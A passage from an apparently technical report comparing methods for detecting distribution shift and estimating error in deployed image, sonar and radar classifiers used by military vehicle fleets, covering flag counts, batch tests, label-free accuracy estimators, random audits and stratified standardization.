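| Shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one class left, some images altered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
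| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 50% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 37% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| One class made rarer or removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The top row is close to the truck example. Some of its images also had medium alterations, but those alterations alone were detected in only 37% of trials with 20 images, so the loss of nine classes probably accounts for most of the difference. Losing part or all of one class out of ten was far harder to detect.

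Rabanser and colleagues also tested for shift using only the classifier's chosen labels, without its probabilities. With 1,000 images, a chi-squared test on the labels detected 46% of shifts, compared with 70% for the probabilities. The two figures come from different tests, but they fit the argument that reducing a score to a verdict discards useful information.

Comparing batches worked less well when Rabanser and colleagues shifted only some of the images. When the shift affected 10% of the images, the best tests detected it in 25% of trials with 100 images and 54% of trials with 1,000. They suggest that outlier detection, which examines inputs one at a time, might suit partial shifts better. An example would be a new type of mine that appears in one sonar picture in twenty.

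A batch test can also detect differences that don't matter. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits differ significantly, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference harmless to the classifier.

### Testing whether a classifier keeps its coverage

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a batch test based on abstentions. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is at or above a threshold θ, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. If a fleet logs abstentions as flags, coverage is one minus the flag rate. Unlike a flag count, the test checks coverage at ten thresholds.

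To set up the detector, software takes m familiar images and computes a confidence for each, equal to one minus the entropy of the class probabilities. It then searches for ten thresholds whose coverages are spread evenly between 10% and just below 100%. For each threshold it computes a bound b*, the lowest true coverage that is still plausible given the observed coverage ĉ. Formally, b* is the smallest b that satisfies

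Σ C(m, j) bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ 1 − δ, summed from j = 0 to mĉ,

where δ is the accepted risk of error. The sum is the probability that the classifier would answer at most mĉ of the m images if its true coverage were b. With the 49,000 reference images in their experiments, the bound lies within about a percentage point of the observed coverage.

In use, the detector measures coverage at all ten thresholds for each new window of k inputs. Wherever coverage is at or below its bound, the detector records the shortfall. V is the sum of these shortfalls divided by ten, and a t-test checks whether V is significantly above zero.

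Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with shifts that included noise, rotation, zoom, images altered to fool the classifier, and two sets of unusual natural images. The results below are averages over these shifts for one network, ResNet50. AUROC and FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, here apply to whole windows, not single images. They treat familiar windows as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of shifted windows the detector misses when it correctly passes 95% of familiar ones.

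| Window size | Coverage method, AUROC | KS on class probabilities, AUROC | Average entropy, AUROC | Coverage method, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.9% |

The coverage method helped most with windows of 20 to 100 images. With 500 or more, the KS test was as good, and on two smaller networks a simple average of confidence scores did about as well as the batch methods. Speed also matters on a vehicle. With a million reference images, the KS test took 97 seconds per decision, while the coverage method took about half a millisecond because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds.

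The best evidence against a single threshold comes from ImageNet-O, which contains pictures of objects outside the classifier's classes. In a window of 1,000 of these pictures, the bound at 90% coverage held. A detector that flags the least confident tenth of familiar images would therefore have flagged no more images than usual, although every picture was novel. The bounds failed at lower coverages, most clearly around 40%. Over repeated trials, the coverage method perfectly separated ImageNet-O windows from familiar ones when windows had 100 or more images. The average top-class probability had an AUROC of only 0.42 even with 1,000 images. ImageNet-O is unusually hard for confidence scores because it includes only pictures that a ResNet50 classified confidently. An enemy who chooses decoys by trial and error could produce similarly hard images.

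The p-values from this method may be unreliable because each bound limits the classifier's true coverage, while coverage in a small window varies by chance. At the 50% threshold, a window of ten familiar images falls short of its bound more than a third of the time. The t-test also treats the ten results for one image as separate observations, though they overlap heavily. The AUROC and FPR95 figures don't depend on these p-values, but a fleet should set its alarm level by running the detector on many familiar windows.

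### Windows of aerial images

Detectors that scored one image at a time did poorly in the drone experiment by Almansour and Tonguz, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. The classifier's accuracy loss on new scenes depended on its size. The small network, ResNet-18, lost about 14 percentage points, while the largest, ViT-B/16, lost about 7, falling from 98.8% to 91.5%.

Almansour and Tonguz also ran eight batch tests from two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on the network's features in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved as windows grew. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative curves, while KS uses only the largest gap. Cramér–von Mises had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between distributions, rarely detected the shift in small windows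 but did better in larger ones. A detector that works with 16 images in one setting could still behave differently with another network or set of scenes.

They conclude that batch methods generally detect shift better but take longer. Their detection rate covers only shifted windows, so it doesn't measure how often the same tests would raise an alarm over familiar scenes. Comparing one image with a window of 64 also doesn't show whether testing batches works better than counting flags, since a fleet would count flags over many images too.

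In a rough calculation that assumes familiar and novel scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that flags 5% of familiar images will flag about 24% of novel ones. An alarm that goes off at three or more flags in a window of 16 images would then catch about 79% of wholly novel windows and go off on about 4% of familiar ones. Low AUROCs on single images are therefore a weak argument against counting flags. A better argument for comparing whole batches is that a threshold can completely miss some changes, such as the disappearance of nine vehicle types or shifts like ImageNet-O.

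### DataEval and the problem of very large batches

The US military has paid for software that runs these tests. DataEval (2026) acknowledges support from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under a contract. CDAO also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which provides products for testing AI models, according to the office's *Testing and Evaluation*. An earlier DataEval front page describes the library as interoperable with JATIC's tools, and OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists its shift detector as one of them. The detector looks for statistical differences between operational and training data. These sources confirm the library's link to the Pentagon's test program, but they don't show that any fielded fleet uses it.

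DataEval has KS, MMD and several other batch tests, as well as detectors for single inputs. Its documentation describes both kinds as necessary, because a batch test can miss a handful of real anomalies when the rest of the batch dilutes them.

A large fleet also has the opposite problem. With 100,000 inputs, a KS test reports a gap of less than half a percentage point as significant, even if it has no effect on the model's accuracy. DataEval limits this in one of its tests, which compares the average reconstruction error of a batch, ē_test, with the reference average, ē_ref:

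z = (ē_test − ē_ref) / (σ_ref/√n_eff), where n_eff = min(batch size, 75).

Here σ_ref is the standard deviation of the reference errors. The cap gives a batch of 10,000 the same weight as a batch of 75. At the 5% level, the average must rise by 1.645/√75, or about 0.19 standard deviations, to trigger an alarm. Without the cap, a rise of 0.016 standard deviations would be enough for a batch of 10,000.

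The cap applies only when this test treats the data as a single batch. DataEval's version of the test for monitoring over time splits the data into chunks and, by default, sets its limits from the normal variation between reference chunks. DataEval's other tests have no cap, and its documentation warns that they will report practically unimportant differences when batches are very large.

Even a sensible cap can cause a test to miss a serious but rare change. Suppose 5% of inputs have reconstruction errors three standard deviations above normal. The average error rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, so the capped test doesn't raise an alarm, however many inputs arrive. If the errors follow a bell curve, a detector that flags the top 5% of errors on familiar inputs would flag about 91% of these inputs. The overall flag rate would rise from 5% to about 9.3%. With 10,000 inputs, that increase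 is nearly 20 standard errors.

### The reply from those who count flags

Supporters of counting argue first that it requires sending less data. A flag is one bit, while ResNet-18 describes each image with 512 features, which take up 8,192 bits at 16 bits each. The table's figures are for a vehicle that has processed 1,000 inputs, with 16 bits used for every total.

| What the vehicle sends | Bits |
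|---|---|
| Total inputs and total flags | 32 |
| Counts of scores in ten bins | 160 |
| One flag for each input | 1,000 |
| One binned score for each input | 4,000 |
| 512 features for each input | 8,192,000 |

On a link that carries 1,000 bits per second, the features would take over two hours to send and the ten counts less than a second. The coverage method takes little computation, so a vehicle could run the batch test on board and send only the result. But an analyst can't regroup those results by bay or date later, and 200 vehicles could each have too few inputs to confirm a shift that would be obvious in their pooled data.

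Their other objection is that someone has to choose the window and the unit. Nazar's designers preferred a threshold partly to avoid deciding how long a phone should wait for its batch to fill. If a vehicle processes 50 inputs a day, a window of 64 takes more than a day to fill and a window of 1,000 takes 20 days. Twenty vehicles would supply 1,000 inputs in one day, but those inputs might come from twenty different bays. A flag count also needs a period and a set of units, but analysts can add totals later.

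Training data usually cover many places and object types, while a single vehicle might spend a day over bare sand with two types of object. A batch test on that vehicle's window would correctly report a difference from the training data, and would do so on most days in most bays. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) cites a test by Cobb and Van Looveren that allows for such differences in context. The usual p-values also assume that inputs are independent, but successive pictures are not. Rabanser and colleagues left this dependence for future work.

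### Sending binned scores

As a compromise, each vehicle can sort its novelty scores into about ten bins and send the count in each. Part of this method comes from Dadalto and colleagues, who turn any single-input score into a batch test by running KS on the scores in a window. With binned scores, an analyst can compute the gap at each bin edge, as in the table of invented scores above.

Engineers would set the bin edges so that each bin holds 10% of the scores from familiar inputs. For bell-shaped scores, ten such bins keep about 96% of the information about a small rise in the average. Detecting the murky-water shift took 225 inputs with full scores and 730 with flags, and would take about 235 with bins. The bins would also reveal a shift like ImageNet-O, because their edges correspond closely to the thresholds in the coverage method. One extra edge at the flag threshold would preserve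 the ordinary flag count for rare, extreme inputs.

This seems a better choice than sending flags alone for most fleets with weak links, since it adds only a few bytes per period and analysts can still combine the counts by place, date or unit. It wouldn't reliably reveal the change from ten vehicle types to one, because trucks may have similar scores to other vehicles. To detect that change, each vehicle should also send how many times the model predicted each class, which adds another 160 bits for ten classes.

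Binning doesn't improve the score. The distance detector that Li and colleagues tested gave dogs almost the same scores as familiar animals and vehicles, and sorting those scores into ten bins would recover little of what the detector missed. The counts also lose any relationship between features, so they couldn't replace MMD for a fault like the correlated sensor noise. A vehicle could store its features and upload them in port, where bandwidth isn't scarce, but the result might arrive weeks after the shift began.

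## The case for acting only on evidence of error

Flag counts and batch tests measure how far a fleet's inputs have moved from the training data, but they don't measure how often the model is wrong. Some people think a fleet should act only on evidence about the error rate, because conditions change constantly, most changes do little harm, and a model can be badly wrong about inputs that raise no flag.

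### Harmless shifts and confident errors

A harmful shift raises the error rate beyond an agreed limit. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) write this limit as R₀ + ε, where R₀ is the error rate under normal conditions and ε is the largest increase the operator will tolerate. If R₀ is 5% and ε is three percentage points, a fleet would act only when its error rate passed 8%.

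Many shifts never reach such a limit. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, simulated 7,273 shifts, counting repeats, in four public datasets. The shifts involved groups that were rare in the models' training data. Even so, a test that used the correct answers found a rise in average error in only 1,218 cases, about one in six. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a set of income records in which the inputs changed substantially and the model's accuracy went up. More generally, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the correlation between drift measures and lost accuracy weak.

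Some of the evidence that classifiers make confident errors comes from Li and colleagues, who tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers. When set to flag 5% of familiar images, the detectors missed more than 60% of novel images on average. A fleet could still pool counts of flags from such a detector, but crews would get no warning about most novel objects.

Li and colleagues also object to using a classifier to detect shift at all. Engineers design classifiers to give the same answer despite changes such as noise or a different position in the frame, so a good classifier should react little to them. One technique, outlier exposure, trains the model to be unsure about a set of unusual images. It helped the model detect most of the new classes in their tests, but accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. A fleet that retrained its model this way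 to produce better flags might therefore make more errors.

### Which inputs the errors come from

Let f be the flag rate, e_F the error rate on flagged inputs and e_U the error rate on unflagged inputs. The total error rate is

E = f × e_F + (1 − f) × e_U.

| Case | Flag rate | Error on flagged inputs | Error on unflagged inputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 30% | 5% | 6.0% |
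| Flags double, and the extra flagged inputs are hard | 8% | 30% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Flags double, but the extra flagged inputs are easy | 8% | 17.5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| Flags stay level, but unflagged inputs get harder | 4% | 30% | 12% | 12.7% |

At the start, the model is six times as likely to be wrong about a flagged input as about an unflagged one, but unflagged inputs are so common that they produce four fifths of the errors. Doubling the flag rate adds one percentage point to the total error if the extra inputs are as hard for the model as the original flagged ones, and nothing if they are as easy as unflagged inputs. In the last row, the total error more than doubles while the flag rate stays the same. This could happen if an enemy vehicle looks like a familiar harmless one. For extra flagged inputs alone to raise the total error as much, the flag rate would have to rise from 4% to about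 31%.

If the system abstains on every flagged input, its error rate on the inputs it answers is e_U. Doubling the flags then leaves more inputs unanswered but adds no wrong answers, whereas in the last row the error rate rises from 5% to 12%.

Supporters of counting flags can reply that the flag rate, f, and the error rate on unflagged inputs, e_U, may rise together. Murky water pushes some images past the threshold and probably makes the others harder to read. If e_U rose from 5% to 8% when the flag rate doubled, the total error would reach 9.8%, and the flags would have given a useful warning. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether e_U rises with f, which someone could measure.

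### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy without correct answers from the field. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift.

For example, suppose a model labels round objects as mines and all others as rocks. Half the training objects were mines, and 90% of the mines and 30% of the rocks looked round. The model therefore labeled 80% of them correctly. In the field, the share of round objects falls from 60% to 36%.

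- If this is covariate shift, a round object is still a mine 75% of the time, as in training, and accuracy rises to 83%.
- If it is label shift, mines look the same as before but now make up only 10% of objects, and accuracy falls to 72%.

The fleet collects the same mix of images in both cases, so the images alone can't show whether the model has got better or worse. Any estimate depends on an assumption about the shift.

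Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), assumes that a threshold chosen on familiar data will keep its relationship to errors:

1. Engineers run the model on labeled familiar images that it didn't train on and measure its error rate.
2. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it equals that error rate. If the model gets 6% wrong, the threshold goes at the 6th percentile of confidence.
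3. In the field, software counts the share of inputs below the threshold. This share is the estimated error rate.

ATC is therefore a flag rate with a specially chosen threshold. The flagged inputs don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. Among 10,000 familiar images with 600 errors, the threshold might flag 250 errors and 350 correct answers, and miss the other 350 errors. The estimate is still right because the number of correct answers flagged equals the number of errors missed. In the notation above, it is right whenever f(1 − e_F) = (1 − f)e_U. Confident errors break this equality because they add to the unflagged errors without adding flags.

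Each row of the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for one type of network. The average confidence method uses the model's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The disagreement method trains two models and uses the share of inputs on which they differ as the estimate of the error rate.

| Shift | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement |
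|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, collected or drawn differently | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Satellite images from the field | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new kinds within known classes | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects, same kinds as in training | 10.3 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
| Objects, new kinds within known classes | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

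ATC did best in every row, but it was off by 11 to 18 points when known classes contained new kinds of member. A fleet would face this problem if the trucks in a new theater were models missing from its training data. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) later compared methods under covariate and label shift, and found that ATC and two other purpose-built estimators tended to beat methods adapted from related problems. *Suitability Filter* (2025) also uses the model's confidence, in a statistical test that compares a whole field sample with labeled familiar data.

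ATC did much worse in a test on radar at sea. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings that a radar at Yantai, China, made in under three days, as the sea varied from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested each detector on the other 70. To stop easy conditions from dominating the result, they grouped the tests by true error rate and gave each group equal weight. On this measure, ATC was off by 27 points when the detector only had to tell targets from sea clutter, and by about 32 points with five classes. It underestimated the error most when the detector was doing worst and a warning mattered most.

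Zang and colleagues' own method was off by only 2 and 6 points. It estimates error by measuring how much probability would have to move between classes to make the detector's output probabilities match the mix of classes in the training data. This works if the true mix stays close to the training mix. If mines became rare, a detector that correctly reported fewer mines would get a high estimated error rate.

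### Flagging likely errors instead of novel inputs

A fleet could also keep counting flags but flag the inputs that the model has probably got wrong. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model, on labeled data, to predict the size of the first model's errors. They choose a cut-off for the predicted error that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags. In the field, their test takes the share of inputs above the cut-off, subtracts the share of false flags seen in the labeled data, and allows a margin for chance. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than the share of large errors that the cut-off caught in the labeled data.

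The subtraction is valid only if false flags are no more common in the field than in the labeled data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but a fleet operating in unfamiliar yet easy conditions could violate it and trigger a false alarm.

In a test on US census records, the method monitored income models that were each trained on one state's 2014 data and run on other states and years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 inputs after the shift began. A simpler test, which tracked the average predicted error, detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. Sorting inputs into likely and unlikely errors was more reliable here than predicting the size of each error.

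D3M, the monitor described in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, looks for disagreement among slightly different versions of the same model. It works in three stages:

1. **Train.** For each input, the model's last layer learns to produce a range of plausible class scores instead of a single set. Software can then draw many alternative sets of answers for a batch.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of familiar inputs, draws the alternative answers and finds the set that differs most from the model's usual answers. It records the share of inputs on which they differ, then repeats this for many batches.
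3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the same maximum disagreement for a batch from the field. It raises an alarm if the result reaches a high percentile of the familiar values, such as the 90th.

If the 90th percentile were 11 disagreements in a batch of 50, the alarm would go off at 11 or more. D3M doesn't store the training data or retrain the model in the field, so it could run on a vehicle with limited storage and computing power. The table shows how often it detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy.

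| Harmful shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Everyday photographs from a new collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The heart results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 inputs. The D3M paper reports that the method is noisier than its rivals on small batches and needs careful tuning. At some sampling temperatures, it detects every harmful shift but also raises an alarm on every harmless one.

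D3M was also tested on a harmless shift. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days was run on later records, half a year at a time. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the rival methods. When the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and patients of other ages were added, accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the rival methods all detected the change.

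D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and its alternative answers all come from the same internal features. A decoy with the features of a familiar harmless object could get the same wrong answer every time and cause no disagreement. Training a second model separately may not solve this because, as Zang and colleagues point out, two models with the same training data and design can make the same mistakes.

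### When labels come late or not at all

Supporters of counting flags reply that a fleet that acts only on evidence of error may wait for evidence that never arrives. Zang and colleagues note that radar operators can rarely verify uncooperative targets in real time, and that labeling the echoes takes manual checks, corroboration from other sources or later analysis. A sonar flag is available on the day of the pass, but a navy might not send a diver to the suspected mine until weeks later, if it sends one at all.

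The labels that do arrive may also be biased. Crews tend to confirm the outcomes they acted on, and nobody goes back to a patch of seabed that the model wrongly marked as clear. If the fleet eventually confirms 20% of the model's correct answers but only 5% of its errors, the labels will understate the model's error rate.

| True error rate | Confirmed correct answers per 10,000 inputs | Confirmed errors per 10,000 inputs | Apparent error rate |
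|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,880 | 30 | 1.6% |
| 12% | 1,760 | 60 | 3.3% |

The true error rate doubles to 12%, but the records show 3.3%, well under a limit of 8%. If crews investigate only accidents and complaints, the records will instead overstate the error rate. Collecting more labels in the same way would not correct either bias.

### An audit of flagged and unflagged inputs

A random audit avoids the bias that comes from relying on confirmed outcomes. The fleet stores a random sample of flagged inputs and another of unflagged inputs, including those where the model reported nothing. Reviewers then determine the correct answer for each input without seeing the model's answer. Auditing only flagged inputs would find more errors per label, but it would miss errors on unflagged inputs, the worst case in the earlier table.

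To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the audit needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

independent inputs. For unflagged inputs with a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 1,825, or about 1,800. Another 323 flagged inputs would put their 30% error rate within five points. That wider margin matters little for the total because only 4% of inputs have flags. Together, some 2,150 labels would put the total error at 6.0%, give or take about one point.

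A simple random sample of 2,150 inputs would estimate the total equally well, but it would contain only about 86 flagged inputs, and the margin of error on their error rate would be nearly ten percentage points. The separate samples are worth taking because they show how flags relate to accuracy in the theater.

A smaller audit could still catch a severe problem. Among 200 unflagged inputs, a 5% error rate gives about 10 errors and a 12% error rate gives about 24. An alarm set at 18 or more errors would go off about 1% of the time at the 5% rate and more than 90% of the time at the 12% rate. The calculations for both audit sizes assume independent inputs, so reviewers should draw inputs from many missions.

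Inputs that reviewers can't settle weaken the audit more than a small sample does. If reviewers can't determine the right answer for 180 of 1,800 inputs and find errors in 5% of the rest, the true error rate in the sample could be from 4.5% to 14.5%. Dropping the unsettled inputs would hide this uncertainty, and those inputs are probably harder than average for the model too.

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to get more from a few labels. A helper model guesses the correct answers for many unlabeled inputs, and the labeled sample corrects the helper's bias:

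estimated error = helper's estimate on unlabeled inputs + (true error − helper's estimate) on labeled inputs.

If the helper estimates 8% error on the unlabeled inputs and 7% on the labeled ones, where the true error is 12%, the corrected figure is 8 + (12 − 7) = 13%. The correction works no matter how inaccurate the helper is, as long as the labeled inputs are a random sample from the same conditions.

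In their image test, each time step supplied one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs, and engineers allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. The method using both kinds of input raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using labels alone did so at about step 800. A monitor with no labels hadn't raised an alarm by the end of the test. Having some labels therefore mattered more for detecting the shift than adding unlabeled inputs, which saved only about 40 labels out of 800.

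### Field data that would settle the dispute

To find out whether flags predict errors, a fleet would need audits from many periods and regions, including both harmful and harmless shifts. Each audit should record the flag rate and the error rates on flagged and unflagged inputs. If the error rate on unflagged inputs rose and fell with the flag rate, counting flags would be an easy way to get warnings between audits. If the two rates were unrelated, the fleet would do better to put its effort into labeling. If the true correlation between them were 0.5, a test using about 30 independent periods would detect it roughly four times in five, though sampling error in each audit would increase the number of periods needed.

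Analysts should also check how often the flag rate rose during harmful shifts and during harmless ones. Keeping binned scores and the audited inputs would let them run the batch tests, ATC and D3M on the same periods. A navy could begin with exercises in which it lays practice mines, because it would know every correct answer. An official test dataset wouldn't show how errors change with the theater.

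The Yantai radar recordings are the closest public substitute. ATC's share of low-confidence inputs is a kind of flag rate, and Zang and colleagues compared it with the true error rate in 560 combinations of detector and recording. In bad conditions the share was far below the true error rate, which counts against using a flag rate to estimate the error rate. But for an alarm, the flag rate only has to rise noticeably when errors do, and it could still do that while being far too low.

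## Separating a changed world from a changed place, season or mission

A fleet's flag rate can jump because commanders have sent the fleet somewhere else, even if nothing about the theater has changed. Place, season and type of mission all affect how many inputs look unfamiliar to a detector, so an analyst has to separate these effects from the rest of the rise to tell whether the world has changed.

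### How a new mission mix moves the rate

Suppose a fleet's drones fly over desert and coast, and the detector flags 2% of desert images and 8% of coastal ones, perhaps because the training data contained more desert. The table shows the fleet over three months.

| Month | Desert flag rate | Coastal flag rate | Mix (desert/coast) | Pooled flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2% | 8% | 80/20 | 3.2% |
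| April | 2% | 8% | 30/70 | 6.2% |
| May | 3% | 9% | 95/5 | 3.3% |

The pooled rate nearly doubles in April only because the mission mix has changed. The detector flags desert and coastal images at the same rates as in March. Collecting more data makes it easier to mistake the rise for a change in the world, because with 10,000 images a month the rise is about 17 standard errors.

Both flag rates are one percentage point higher in May than in March, which for the desert is a 50% increase. But the drones have gone back to the desert, where flags are rarer, so the pooled rate is only 0.1 points above March's, a difference well within chance. If 99% of May's images had come from the desert, the pooled rate would have fallen to 3.1% even though both separate rates rose. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

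### Standardizing the rate

Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates in a town of pensioners and a town of young families. They often use direct standardization, which applies each group's own rate to a fixed set of shares. For a fleet, the standardized rate is

r_std = Σ w_s × (flags in stratum s ÷ inputs in stratum s),

where w_s is the reference share of stratum s and the shares add up to 1. With March's mix as the reference, April's standardized rate is 3.2%, the same as in March. May's is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 9% = 4.2%.

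The same arithmetic explains why the pooled rate hardly moved in May. At March's flag rates, May's mix would have given 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 8% = 2.3%, so the change in mix lowered the pooled rate by 0.9 percentage points. The higher flag rates raised it by 1 point, for a net rise of 0.1.

Standardizing makes the rate less precise. Only 500 of May's 10,000 images come from the coast, but they get a fifth of the weight and account for more than three quarters of the variance. The standard error is 0.29 points, compared with 0.18 for the pooled rate. The one-point rise is still about 3.4 standard errors.

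Indirect standardization avoids giving so much weight to a few images. The analyst applies March's flag rates to May's images, which gives 190 + 40 = 230 expected flags. The fleet actually sent 330, so the ratio is 1.43, and the excess of 100 flags is nearly seven standard errors. But each month's ratio depends on that month's mix, so ratios from different months aren't strictly comparable. A fleet could use the ratio to detect a change and the directly standardized rate to track it over time.

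The choice of reference shares can determine whether the standardized rate appears to rise or fall. Suppose the desert's flag rate rises from 2% to 4% while the coast's falls from 8% to 4%. With a reference of 80% desert and 20% coast, the standardized rate rises from 3.2% to 4%, but with 30% desert and 70% coast it falls from 6.2% to 4%. An analyst should therefore fix the shares in advance and examine each stratum's rate as well as the standardized rate.

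Nazar searches for an unknown attribute behind a rise in flags, whereas standardization removes the effect of attributes analysts already know about. Standardization can't correct for anything the drift log doesn't record, and it has no flag rate to weight for a stratum whose units don't report.

### A regression for many small strata

Two strata are easy to handle, but six regions, four seasons, five mission types and three sensors make 360 strata. 10,000 images would average only 28 per stratum, and many strata would be empty.

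A multilevel logistic regression needs far fewer images because it builds each stratum's rate out of shared parts. If p is the probability that an input draws a flag, a simple version is

log[p/(1 − p)] = baseline + region + season + mission + sensor + unit + week.

The software estimates each term on the right from the log, including one number for each region. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a flag, so each term multiplies those odds. A winter term that multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise the desert's rate from 2% to about 3% and the coast's from 8% to about 11.5%. The week term matters most for detecting a shift because it captures any rise across the fleet that the other terms don't explain.

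The model is multilevel because it treats the numbers for, say, the regions as draws from a common bell curve whose width it also estimates. A region with little data gets an estimate close to the average of all regions, and one with plenty of data keeps an estimate close to its own rate. Statisticians describe this as borrowing strength. On a plain rate scale, the weight on a region's own rate is roughly

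weight = V_between ÷ (V_between + V_chance),

where V_between is the variance of the true rates across regions and V_chance is the variance from the limited number of inputs.

Suppose the flag rate averages 5% across regions, with a standard deviation of two points, and a new region has four flags on 20 images. Its own rate is 20%, but that rate gets a weight of 0.14, so the estimate is about 7%. With 400 flags on 2,000 images, the weight is 0.94 and the estimate is about 19%. This caution is reasonable when there are many strata. At a true rate of 5%, a stratum with 20 images has a 1.6% chance of showing four or more flags, so about six of 360 such strata would be expected to do so.

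Once the software has a rate for every stratum, including the nearly empty ones, analysts can apply the reference shares as before. Pollsters use the same two steps to estimate opinion in small districts from a national survey.

The regression has two weaknesses for a fleet. It pulls small strata toward the average, which delays the discovery of a new bay that really is strange, so somebody should still look at high raw rates in places new to the fleet. It also can't separate the effects of terms that always change together. If only the northern squadron carries the new camera, more data from that squadron won't show whether the north or the camera is responsible for a high flag rate. Flying a few new cameras in the south and a few old ones in the north would help separate the two effects.

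A sensor term is useful because a new sensor alone can improve or worsen a model's performance. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) compares a model's performance on held-out images from its fine-tuning data with its performance on images from the Kanyini satellite mission. Cloud detection was substantially worse on the Kanyini images, but flood mapping was modestly better.

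### How much place and season matter in overhead imagery

Current models for overhead imagery still lose accuracy when conditions change. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight large models pretrained on Earth observation data, using 11 tasks and five types of shift, including new places, periods and sensors. The models did around 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their size, design or training method. They were about as robust as general vision models and models trained from scratch for the task.

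The size of the loss varies. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detection from drones and ground vehicles, every detector did worse on shifted images. The most robust detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score up to 1 that penalizes missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, fell from 0.880 to 0.799. A new place can also matter very little. *WILDS* (2020) reports only a small drop when a model trained on pictures taken from cars in New York was tested on pictures from California.

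Training methods designed to help models generalize have not removed the effect of place. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, found that recent methods of this kind performed weakly across world regions. Ordinary training starting from CLIP, a large general-purpose vision model, did better than some of them.

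Most of these tests don't show which difference lowered performance. In the experiment by Almansour and Tonguz, the small network did somewhat better on a second new collection of aerial scenes, with 88% accuracy. They acknowledge that changing collections can mix several sources of variation. *RSPDBench* (2026) criticizes earlier shift benchmarks on the same grounds. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), the images in DOTAv2, a common aerial benchmark, are concentrated in certain places and times, which creates strong confounds. A fleet that patrols the north in summer and the south in winter would likewise produce a log in which place and season are confounded.

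#### Buildings around Warsaw

*Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the season because it kept the place the same. The team trained models to find buildings in satellite images of the Warsaw area taken on 65 dates between 2019 and 2025. For each calendar month, they chose the model that did best on a validation area, then ran it on eight separate test areas in every image from that month. They measured accuracy with intersection over union (IoU), the area where predicted and true buildings overlap divided by the total area covered by either. The table gives their results for images corrected for atmospheric effects.

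| Month | IoU in the validation area, on the chosen date | Median IoU in the test areas, on all dates that month |
|---|---|---|
| February | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| May | 0.421 | 0.423 |
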